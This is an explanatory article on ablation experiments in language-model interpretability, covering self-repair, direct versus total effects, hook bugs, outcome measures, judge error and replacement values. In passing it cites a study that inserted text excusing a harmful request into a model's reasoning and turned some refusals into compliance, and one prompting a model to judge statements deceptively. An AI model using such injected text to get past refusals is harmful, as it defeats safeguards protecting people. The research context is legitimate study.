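# Self-repair and ablation artifacts when testing what model components cause

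## What an ablation test is supposed to show

Ablation is an experimental method for finding out what the parts of a neural network contribute to its behaviour. A researcher replaces the activity of one part with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, lets the rest of the network run, and measures the change in the output. Language model researchers use ablation mainly to test causal claims, such as that a certain part produces factual recall, refusal or hallucination. Hallucination here means confident output that is false or unsupported. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as content that neither the context nor the facts support.

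Ablation resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, but the experimenter has more information. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that someone who intervenes on a network knows its whole causal graph, down to single parameters, and can read every variable at once. However, the parameters have no obvious meaning, and it is easy to draw the wrong causal conclusion from a measured change.

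### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer uses the current vector to compute something and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and all earlier outputs, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

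Two kinds of components add to the stream, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between token positions by taking something from the stream at one position and adding it at another. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are summed. An MLP consists of neurons and works on each position separately. In the classic design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Even a small model like Gemma 3 4B, one of the two models that Cavus and colleagues studied, has 348,160 neurons.

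Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as a main reason researchers look for other units. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is the amount of that direction present on a given input. Researchers can ablate a feature by subtracting its direction, multiplied by its activation, from the residual stream.

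Here, "component" means anything in a model whose activity a researcher can change on its own, such as a head, neuron, layer, direction or feature.

### Why prediction is not enough

Suppose a feature is active whenever a model is about to give a false answer. The feature may cause the false answer, or it may be a by-product of whatever does. For example, an earlier layer may detect that the question is about an obscure person, which activates the feature and separately leads the model to invent an answer. The feature predicts hallucination equally well in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by observation alone. An ablation test removes the feature, which should change the answers only if the feature causes them.

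Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran such a comparison on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They started with a truth probe, a linear classifier that predicts truthfulness from the model's activations. They ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating features from the overlap flipped the answer on 10.5% of statements, averaged over five resamplings. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped 5.9%, and ablating random features flipped 1.0%.

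The shared features led partly because they were selected for sensitivity to the same output that the ablation then measured. The middle figure is more instructive. Features aligned with an accurate probe were more likely to matter, but ablating a whole set of them left more than nine in ten answers unchanged. The study covers one model, one layer and one task. Cavus and colleagues report a similar gap for "hallucination neurons", which predicted hallucination well in two tests, but suppressing them changed accuracy by only 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points.

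### Total effect and direct effect

"The change in the output" can mean two quantities. Let *x* be the prompt, *C* the component, *c̃* the replacement value, and *Y* the output measure, such as the logit of the correct answer. The notation do(*C* = *c̃*) means that the researcher sets *C* to *c̃* regardless of the value it would otherwise have taken.

The total effect is the output of the intact model minus the output after the replacement, with everything downstream free to respond:

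TE = Y(x) − Y(x | do(C = c̃))

The direct effect is the output of the intact model minus the output after the replacement, with all later components *M* held at the values *m(x)* that they had in the intact run:

DE = Y(x) − Y(x | do(C = c̃, M = m(x)))

With the order of subtraction used here, which Barez and colleagues also follow, a positive number means that the component raised the output. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so an ablation that lowers the output gives a negative number.

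An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, *Successor Heads* (2023) subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adds the replacement there, so the change does not affect any later component. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct effect on a token's logit is (*c* − *c̃*) · *w* / *σ* if the researcher also fixes the final rescaling factor *σ* at its value in the intact model. Here *c* is the component's normal output, *c̃* is its replacement, and *w* is the unembedding direction for that token. Only a component at the position where the model makes its prediction can have a direct effect, because anything at an earlier token has to pass through an attention head first.

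Take a model with three components, where each row gives the contribution to the logit of the correct answer:

| | Intact run | A replaced, B and C held fixed | A replaced, B and C free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early head) | +3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B (later head) | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| C (later MLP) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The direct effect of A is 3.0 − 0.0 = 3.0, and its total effect is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. When A is ablated, B contributes more and C subtracts less, which together restore two of the three lost points. This compensation is called self-repair. Someone who saw only the total effect would rank A equal to a component that adds one point and has no backup.

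A component's total effect can also be larger than its direct effect. An early component may contribute nothing directly to the answer but supply information that later components use. McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of a seven-billion-parameter model had large total effects and almost no direct effects when the model answered factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, however, the direct effect was larger. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large everywhere, since ablating a component should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

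The indirect effect is what a component does through later ones. In the example, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives an indirect effect of −2.0, which is exact because the logit is a plain sum. In a real transformer, the subtraction is an approximation because the final rescaling depends on the whole vector. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied this family of measures to gender bias in language models, warns that the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only under further assumptions such as linearity.

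### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Researchers use ablations to support claims of very different strength. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, arranges them on a ladder from correlation to mechanistic role. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the older hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened on this very input). For the purposes of testing a component, five steps are useful:

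| | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The component predicts the behaviour | Its activity separates cases with and without the behaviour on fresh inputs |
| 2 | Altering it changes the behaviour | A non-zero total effect, averaged over a stated set of prompts |
| 3 | The change exceeds that from comparable components | A larger effect than the same intervention has on random components of equal number, type and layer |
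| 4 | The behaviour needs it | Loss of the behaviour without the component, plus a statement of what was free to compensate |
| 5 | It carries the variable that the hypothesis names | Output that changes as the hypothesis predicts when the component takes its value from a chosen second input |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They graded the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so the count includes loosely worded claims as well as overreaching ones. They attribute the problem more to immature terminology than to unreliable findings.

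An intervention effect alone is weak evidence of what a component does. It is established only for the prompts tested and the replacement value used. Almost any damage to a network also changes something, so the test needs a comparison with matched components. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of models' explanations of their own decisions, one model's intervention effect was statistically distinguishable from zero but fell short of the required excess over a matched control by one to two orders of magnitude.

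Huang gives an example that passes this comparison. GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, had to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind produced an average drop as large as that of the chosen five.

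*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports a comparable result for hallucination in models that process both images and text. Ablating one group of heads reduced the hallucination rate on 500 held-out cases, ablating another group raised it, and ablating the same number of random heads left it near the baseline. The opposite effects of the two groups are hard to explain as general damage to the model.

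A component's measured necessity depends on whether other components may respond to its ablation. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of average performance with the component ablated to average performance with it intact. Applied to the logits of the three-component example, the score for A is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, if B and C may respond, and 1.0 if they may not. Both scores are correct, but the first shows whether the model can do without A, while the second shows whether the answer it actually gave relied on A. Joshi and colleagues accordingly treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which is not well defined until the researcher specifies what stays fixed. They also warn against inferring necessity from sufficiency, because other routes may lead to the same output even if some intervention on a component is enough to shift the behaviour.

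The last claim concerns content, and a solid effect does not necessarily establish it. Huang's five heads mattered somewhat more for copying than for an arithmetic task, but the difference was weak against random heads (p = 0.078) and weaker still in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features, the answer changed from "True" to "False" on 86 of 800 statements and from "False" to "True" on 4. They read this as the loss of a truth signal that had counted in favour of "True", but features that favour the word "True" whatever the statement would produce the same lopsided count. To separate the two readings, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, giving the features the values they take on a statement of the opposite truth value and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

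### The two errors

An ablation test can miss an important component because later components make up for its loss. It can also make an inert component look important, because the replacement value pushes the model into an internal state that it never reaches on natural inputs, which damages the output.

The first error has a long history. Michel, Levy and Neubig reported in 2019 that many attention heads could be pruned from trained models without harming overall performance. Huang cites this result but cautions that a prunable head may still have been doing something specific to a task. McGrath and colleagues found that, in their data, more important components were more likely to be robust to ablation.

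The second error may affect Huang's positive result. The model never encountered a head output of exactly zero in training, and Huang did not repeat the test with a milder replacement. Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, so a disturbance there passes through almost the whole network before it reaches the output. The matched controls make it unlikely that zeroing arbitrary heads would have had as large an effect, but they cannot separate the part of the 0.412 caused by the missing computation from the part caused by the unfamiliar zeros.

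Both errors can occur in one measurement. Compensation then shrinks the total effect while the disturbance inflates it, so a moderate, plausible number may result from two large errors that partly cancel.

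## Choosing the outcome measure, the controls and the exact point of intervention

Before running an ablation, a researcher must decide what to remove, where in the computation to remove it, how to score the output and what to compare the score with. In Huang's study of GPT-2 small, each of the last three choices changed the conclusion.

### What the ablation removes

For an attention head, the researcher replaces a whole vector at each token position, and for an MLP neuron, a single number. (Which value to put there is a separate choice.)

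Ablating a direction works differently, because a direction belongs to no single component. If *h* is the residual stream at some position and *d* is a vector of length 1, the ablated stream is

h′ = h − (h · d) d

This removes everything that any earlier component has written along *d*. Ablating a sparse-autoencoder feature with the same direction removes only the feature's own activation *z* times *d*:

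h′ = h − z d

Ablating an autoencoder feature and ablating its direction usually give different results because the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary overlap. For example, if feature 1 in a two-dimensional stream has direction (1, 0) and activation 4, and feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5, the stream is (4, 0) + (3, 4) = (7, 4). Ablating feature 1 leaves (3, 4), which still has 3 units along feature 1's direction that come from feature 2. Ablating the direction removes those 3 units too, leaving (0, 4).

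An autoencoder also never rebuilds the stream perfectly, so the true stream is the reconstruction plus an error *e*. If a researcher sets one feature to zero and passes the decoder's output to the next layer, the model loses *e* as well as the feature, and the output can change even if the feature does nothing. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image features, avoids this by keeping the original activations and adding only the change in the chosen feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also keeps the error term when ablating features in language models. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) instead runs the autoencoder in the baseline as well. Both sides of the comparison then include any reconstruction error, but the result describes the model with an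 autoencoder inserted.

Even a clean feature ablation may leave the information in place. An autoencoder can split one concept across several features that are active together, and a second autoencoder trained from another random seed may split it differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore matches a feature in one autoencoder with both its nearest counterpart in another and combinations of up to eight features. Hardy and Padó mention a related problem, feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. A null result from ablating one feature is therefore only weak evidence that the concept it represents has no effect.

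The choice of token positions also matters. Guo and colleagues ablate a feature at every position except the first. They point out that if a feature is active only before the last position, a probe fitted at the last position predicts that ablating the feature will change nothing, although the ablation may well change the answer.

### Where the hook goes

Researchers usually intervene through a hook, which is code that runs when the model reaches a certain module and can overwrite the module's input or output. Huang's audit shows how much the results depend on choosing the right hook.

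GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. At each position, a head produces 64 numbers. The attention block places the outputs of its twelve heads side by side, which gives a list of 768 numbers, and multiplies this list by a matrix called the output projection before adding the result to the residual stream. With *z₁* to *z₁₂* for the heads' outputs and *W₁* to *W₁₂* for the matching slices of the matrix, the result is

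o = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z₁₂W₁₂

Each term in this sum is a list of 768 numbers, so each number in *o* can contain a contribution from all twelve heads.

A hook on the input of the projection can set *z₁* to zero, which removes *z₁W₁* and nothing else. A hook on the output of the attention block can't isolate head 1, because the heads' contributions have already been added together. If it zeroes the first 64 numbers of *o*, it deletes what all twelve heads contributed to those 64 channels and leaves whatever head 1 contributed to the other 704. The mistake is easy to make because *o* has the same length as the input of the projection, so the code runs without an error. The faulty version in Huang's experiment came from existing code.

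Huang measured the effect of all 144 heads on the copying task with both hooks. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the top five heads in each set did not overlap. On average, the two measurements of a head differed by 0.067 nats (units of log-probability with natural logarithms). Huang calls this difference comparable to the effect of the five heads that the correct method selected, but it is only about a sixth of that effect. It is still more than twice the average effect of a randomly drawn head. The result was the same on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, with a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

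A few automatic tests can catch this kind of bug. Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input, that it leaves every other channel unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output exactly.

The OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models rescale the attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, added up what the components of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct appeared to write along one direction and got 3.05 times the true amount. Including the rescaling brought the ratio to 0.9999. An ablation that runs the real model avoids this error, but a direct effect calculated from a head's raw output would be far too large.

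### Accuracy, log-probability and logit difference

Huang used the same experiment to compare two outcome measures, accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer. GPT-2 small solved none of 200 addition problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, and accuracy would fall only if an ablation pushed the right word out of first place. The log-probability averaged −7.44 nats for addition and −0.83 for copying, so it could rise or fall on both tasks. A loss of 0.412 nats, the average for the five selected heads, lowers the typical probability of the right word from about 0.44 to 0.29. The word can easily still be the model's top guess at 0.29, in which case accuracy would not change.

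Log-probability can also understate large internal changes when a prediction is already nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a prediction rising from 99% to 99.9999%, where the logit has to increase by 9.22 but the log-probability rises by only 0.01. Raw probability is even less consistent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The choice of measure can therefore change which parts of a model look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the same interventions on GPT-2 XL made the last token of a sentence's subject look much more important when the measure was probability than when it was the difference between two logits.

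Where the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It is almost a linear function of the residual stream, so a component's measured contribution depends little on what the other components add. It also cancels out the effect of components that raise both logits equally. They consider accuracy acceptable for confirming a finished hypothesis, but too coarse for finding components that each contribute a little.

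### Measuring hallucination

For hallucination, the logit difference measures the margin between a false answer and a true one. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* uses questions that presuppose the wrong object in an image, and subtracts the log-probability of the true object from that of the false one. Both answers are single tokens, so the margin takes only one pass through the model to compute, and the researchers could score every head on 256 examples. However, the model already favours the false answer on many of these questions, so any damage that makes its predictions more uniform will shrink the margin and look like a reduction in hallucination. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit differences in general have this problem, and recommend checking each answer's score separately.

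Teacher forcing extends the measurement to longer text. The researcher feeds the model a fixed text and records the probability it gives to each token. *Focus Matters* (2026) applies this to image captions that mention objects not in the picture. One intervention on the model's attention lowered the average log-probability of the invented objects by 0.156 and that of real objects by only 0.020, which suggests that it did more than make the model less likely to name objects in general. Because the text is fixed, teacher forcing can't show whether the model would replace one invented object with another when writing its own captions.

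To find out whether an intervention reduces hallucinations in free text, the researcher has to let the model write freely and count them. In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of measure reversed the ranking of two methods. They worked with VILA-U, a model that takes images and text, and compared zeroing the first layer's attention output with a tuned version of DoLA, which adjusts the final scores by contrasting early and late layers. DoLA did better on yes/no questions about which objects an image contains. In free captions, the ablation did better. It lowered the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image from 10.3% to 7.1%, while DoLA lowered it only to 9.9%.

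The ablated captions were also half as long, which leaves less room for error. When Hegde and colleagues cut the original captions to the same length, the original rate fell to 9.5%, so about 2.4 points of the 3.2-point improvement remained. The ablated captions also named fewer of the objects that were present, 51.6% instead of 58.5%.

In another model, Liquid, the same ablation reduced "yes" answers from 78% to 0% and made every free caption empty. Some of this change would raise the model's score on a benchmark that rewards "no". Hegde and colleagues therefore require that the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits still varies from image to image and stays at least half a logit higher on average when "yes" is correct.

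The opposite error is to count broken output as hallucination. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), a study of speech recognition, a language model classified 354 outputs from altered models and labelled none of them a fluent fabrication. Removing the last stage of the encoder produced repetition and collapse, so the resulting rise in errors did not show that the model had begun to hallucinate.

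Refusals can lower a hallucination rate without making the model more truthful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma about 3%. Among attempted answers, the hallucination rates still differ, at 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma. An ablation that only made a model more cautious could produce the same gap. Abstaining can still be useful, because a model may learn to decline mainly the questions it would get wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model declined 55.2% of the questions in one set after training, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the correct, false and declined shares of all questions, before and after the ablation.

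### Errors by the judge

Free text needs a judge, and researchers usually give this job to another language model. Let *θ* be the true hallucination rate, *q₁* the share of hallucinations that the judge flags and *q₀* the share of sound answers that it passes. The rate that the judge reports is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the judge is equally reliable on both runs, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *q₁* + *q₀* − 1. With both values at 0.85, a true fall of 5 points is measured as 3.5 points. Fiedler (2026) derives this for accuracy in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and the algebra is the same for hallucination.

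The problem is worse if the ablation changes how the answers read, because the judge's error rates may then change too. Suppose the true hallucination rate is 40% in both runs, and the judge reports 43% for the intact model. The ablated model writes shorter answers, and the judge catches only 75% of the hallucinations in them, so it reports 39%. The ablation then appears to lower the hallucination rate by 4 percentage points, although the true rate has not changed.

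*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Applying the intact model's values of *q₀* and *q₁* to both runs in the example increases the false improvement from 4 points to 5.7. Fiedler found the same problem when comparing two models. On biology questions, one judge's *q₁* + *q₀* − 1 was 0.094 for one model's answers and 0.382 for the other's. In one of the two subjects he examined, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result with the wrong sign. The remedy is to check a random sample of answers from each run by hand. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance* reports agreement between two judges, with a kappa of 0.784 to 0.863 (1 would be perfect). Such agreement is reassuring but does not rule out errors that both judges share.

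### Held-out data and matched controls

A researcher who measures many components and reports the largest effect tends to overstate it, since some components reach the top by luck. Huang guarded against this by splitting the copying examples into two halves. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so luck played little part. The risk is greater with autoencoder features, which number in the thousands. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to test them.

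They also found that the usual methods of selecting features predict the features' effects poorly. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that one statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the change to the model's activations was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the results, but across all single-feature ablations with a non-zero effect, an estimate from the model's gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

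Huang compares the held-out effects with two random controls. The control that draws heads from the same layers as the selected heads matters because three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, where intervening on any head might be unusually disruptive. The figures below are average losses of log-probability in nats, and the ranges contain the middle 90% of the random draws.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
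|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Random heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

Huang ablated every head separately and built the random sets by resampling the 144 results, so the controls took no extra computing time. The 0.412 is therefore an average over five single-head ablations, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five heads are ablated together.

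For directions and features, a random control should also match the size of the intervention. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends random directions of equal magnitude, paraphrases that preserve the fact, and matched statements with reversed labels. Studies of neurons that predict hallucination, such as *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), use random neurons as controls.

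### An off-target task

In the last two rows of the table, the evidence that GPT-2 small's selected heads matter for copying in particular is weak. The effect of ablating them was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on addition (p = 0.078), which implies that about two thirds of the effect on copying was also present on addition. In the larger repeat, which Huang had committed to report whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although ablating the selected heads still affected copying more than ablating either kind of random heads. On DistilGPT2 the specificity test succeeded (p = 0.001).

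However, addition is an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small can't do it. If the model never gets the answers right, a change in their log-probability may reflect a general bias toward certain numbers more than any ability to add. An off-target task that the model performs well but not perfectly would make the test easier to interpret.

Hardy and Padó tested for specificity when they looked for autoencoder features that detect grammatical errors. They required that ablating the features make ungrammatical sentences more likely, leave the likelihood of grammatical ones nearly unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. The first requirement was widely met across six models and 13 types of error, but all three were met together, with statistical significance, for only one type of error in one model. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, ablating 15 candidate features raised the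 log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.021. But ablating the candidate features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229, so the effect was not specific to ungrammatical sentences.

For hallucination, the natural off-target measure is accuracy on questions that do not provoke it. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance* reports this accuracy for an intervention that silences the heads driving hallucination only when it detects a conflict between text and image. In LLaVA-7B, hallucination fell from 86% to 68%, but accuracy on the harmless versions of the questions also fell, from 63% to 57%.

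### When no effect appears

A non-significant result may mean that the component does nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect what it does. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted text excusing a harmful request into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, none of seven refusals turned into compliance. For zero events in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 0.43 here. The exact limit is about 0.35, and either limit leaves room for a substantial effect. In a later test with a graded series of such texts, the strongest turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance.

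Researchers can estimate in advance how small an effect an experiment can detect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a standard formula, in which the smallest effect a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose an ablation changes the verdict on 10% of 500 answers, about equally in both directions. The standard error of the change in the hallucination rate is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 4 points. The test would usually miss a real reduction of 2 points. Halving the smallest detectable effect requires four times as many answers.

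To claim that a component is inert, a researcher needs an interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fixes a band of ±0.4 standard deviations before the experiment and accepts a null only if the whole 95% interval falls inside it. One result passed, with an interval from −0.334 to 0.139, but its 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts. Measurements from the same prompt are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the narrowest band the data support. In the example with 500 answers, an observed change of half a point would support a claim that the true change is smaller than about 2.8 points. Whether that counts as inert depends on how large an effect the original claim needs.

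More data won't help if the outcome is already near its minimum or maximum. Hegde and colleagues found the suspected attention pattern in Lumina-mGPT, but ablating it had no visible effect because the model already answered "yes" to only 0.07% of questions. Reblitz-Richardson had the same problem with refusals in Llama-3.1, where an intervention gave erratic results on prompts that the model almost always refused. The same intervention consistently shifted the model's moral judgements, which showed that it worked and that the refusal score was the problem. A null result is much more convincing when the same intervention has a known effect on another outcome.

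## Choosing what to put in the component's place

Later layers always receive some value from an ablated component, so the researcher has to choose one. Huang used zero, the easiest value to implement, for every head in GPT-2 small. The choice strongly affects the result. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, studied the same model on a different task and found that zeroing the typical component did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant.

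### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. Deletion, the only one an ablation test is meant to measure, happens when the component's value gave later layers information about the prompt and the replacement does not. Spoofing happens when the replacement carries false information. Later layers may then respond as they would to a different prompt, or they may receive a combination of signals that no training text produced.

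In their example, a model has two possible prompts and two possible answers, and one component alone determines the answer. If the component's information is missing, the sensible output is 50% for each answer, which raises the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the researcher inserts the component's value from the other prompt, the model puts all its probability on the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. The component's information about the actual prompt is gone in both cases, so the difference in loss is entirely due to spoofing.

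### The replacement values

As before, *c̃* is the replacement value. Let *c(x)* be the component's normal value on prompt *x*, and *D* a reference dataset of prompts.

Zero ablation sets

c̃ = 0

and answers the question of what the model would do if someone deleted the component. In a transformer this is literally the same operation, since heads and MLPs only add to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this equivalence to shrink models. Zeroing removes everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Whether it also inserts something false depends on how often the component is naturally at zero. A sparse-autoencoder feature is inactive on most inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for it. For an attention head, zero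 may never occur. Li and Janson mention one exception, models trained with dropout, a method that zeroes random parts of the network during training. Such models are used to zeros, but the same training encourages redundancy, which makes it harder to say what any single component does.

Mean ablation sets

c̃ = average of c(x′) over all x′ in D

and asks whether it matters that the component varies from prompt to prompt. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that it amounts to replacing the component with a fixed bias. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, stress, it removes only the information that varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant. If every prompt in *D* calls for a person's name, the component can still signal that the answer is a name.

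The result of mean ablation depends critically on *D*, the dataset used to compute the mean. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on every question about an invented person and 0 on all other questions. If *D* contains only questions about invented people, the mean is 10, and mean ablation changes nothing on those questions even if the neuron causes every false answer. *D* also has to include prompts that don't provoke the behaviour. With an equal mix, the mean is 5, which removes the distinction between the two kinds of question, but the neuron never takes that value.

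Resample ablation sets

c̃ = c(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D

and asks whether the output depends on the component having the value that belongs to this prompt. The component does produce the replacement value on real inputs, which is an advantage over zero and the mean. However, the rest of the residual stream still describes *x*, so the two may conflict. Resampling also inserts specific information about another prompt.

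A matched counterfactual replaces the random prompt with an edited copy of the original:

c̃ = c(π(x))

Here *π(x)* is a version of *x* that differs only in the information under study, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". This tests whether the component carries the difference between the two prompts. Everything the prompts share stays in place, including the grammar and the fact that the answer is a city. The component now points to Rome, so the researcher knows exactly what false information it supplies. If the researcher also predicts how the output should change, the test becomes an interchange intervention, which a later section covers.

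Matched pairs have two drawbacks, according to Li and Janson. The replacement still depends on *x*, so it can carry useful information about the original prompt. The pairs also take ingenuity to construct, and for broad behaviours there may be no suitable edit. Hallucination is probably one of these behaviours, because changing an obscure person's name to a famous one changes much more than whether the model can answer correctly.

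Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. It measures how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt. A later subsection gives the formula.

Computing any of these values takes some care when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson average separately at each token position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions. If only one prompt reaches a position, the average there is that prompt's own value, so mean ablation would remove nothing. They therefore pool all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. When zeroing, they also leave the first position unchanged, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out.

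### Noise and scaling

Gaussian noising corrupts the input instead of a component. The researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, such as the subject of a factual question:

e′ = e + ε

In the usual version, the noise *ε* has a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The researcher then runs the noised prompt again with one component restored to its value from the clean run, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. This tests whether restoring a component can recover the answer, not whether the model needs that component. Noise leaves some information about the subject in place, and may also produce vectors that correspond to no text.

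Scaling multiplies the component's value by a factor:

c̃ = α · c(x)

With *α* = 1 nothing changes, and *α* = 0 is zero ablation. Values in between weaken the component, and values above 1 amplify it. Unless *α* is 0, the result still depends on the prompt, so scaling doesn't fully remove the component's information. It also inherits zero's main problem, because it pulls the component towards a point that may be meaningless for later layers. The alternative is to scale around the mean *μ*:

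c̃ = μ + α · (c(x) − μ)

Here *α* = 0 gives mean ablation.

### A neuron that rests near 5

Take a neuron *N* whose value lies between 4.8 and 5.2 on all natural prompts, with an average of 5. Two later neurons read it. *P* outputs max(0, 2*N* − 9), so it follows *N*'s small variations. *Q* outputs max(0, 4 − *N*), which is zero for every natural value of *N*. The logit of the correct answer gains *P* and loses *Q*. The table shows their combined contribution on two prompts:

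| Natural value of N | Intact | Zero | Mean | Resample (the other prompt's value) | Scaled by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.6 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 5.2 | 1.4 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Zero ablation lowers the logit by 4.6 on one prompt and 5.4 on the other, so *N* appears vital. Mean ablation shifts it by only 0.4, up on one prompt and down on the other. The average drop of 5.0 under zero ablation has two sources. *P* turns off because it requires a constant input of about 5, and this lowers the logit by 1.0. *Q* becomes active for the first time and lowers the logit by the other 4.0. *Q* is a dormant pathway, a route that influences the output only under an intervention. The next section covers how to detect such pathways.

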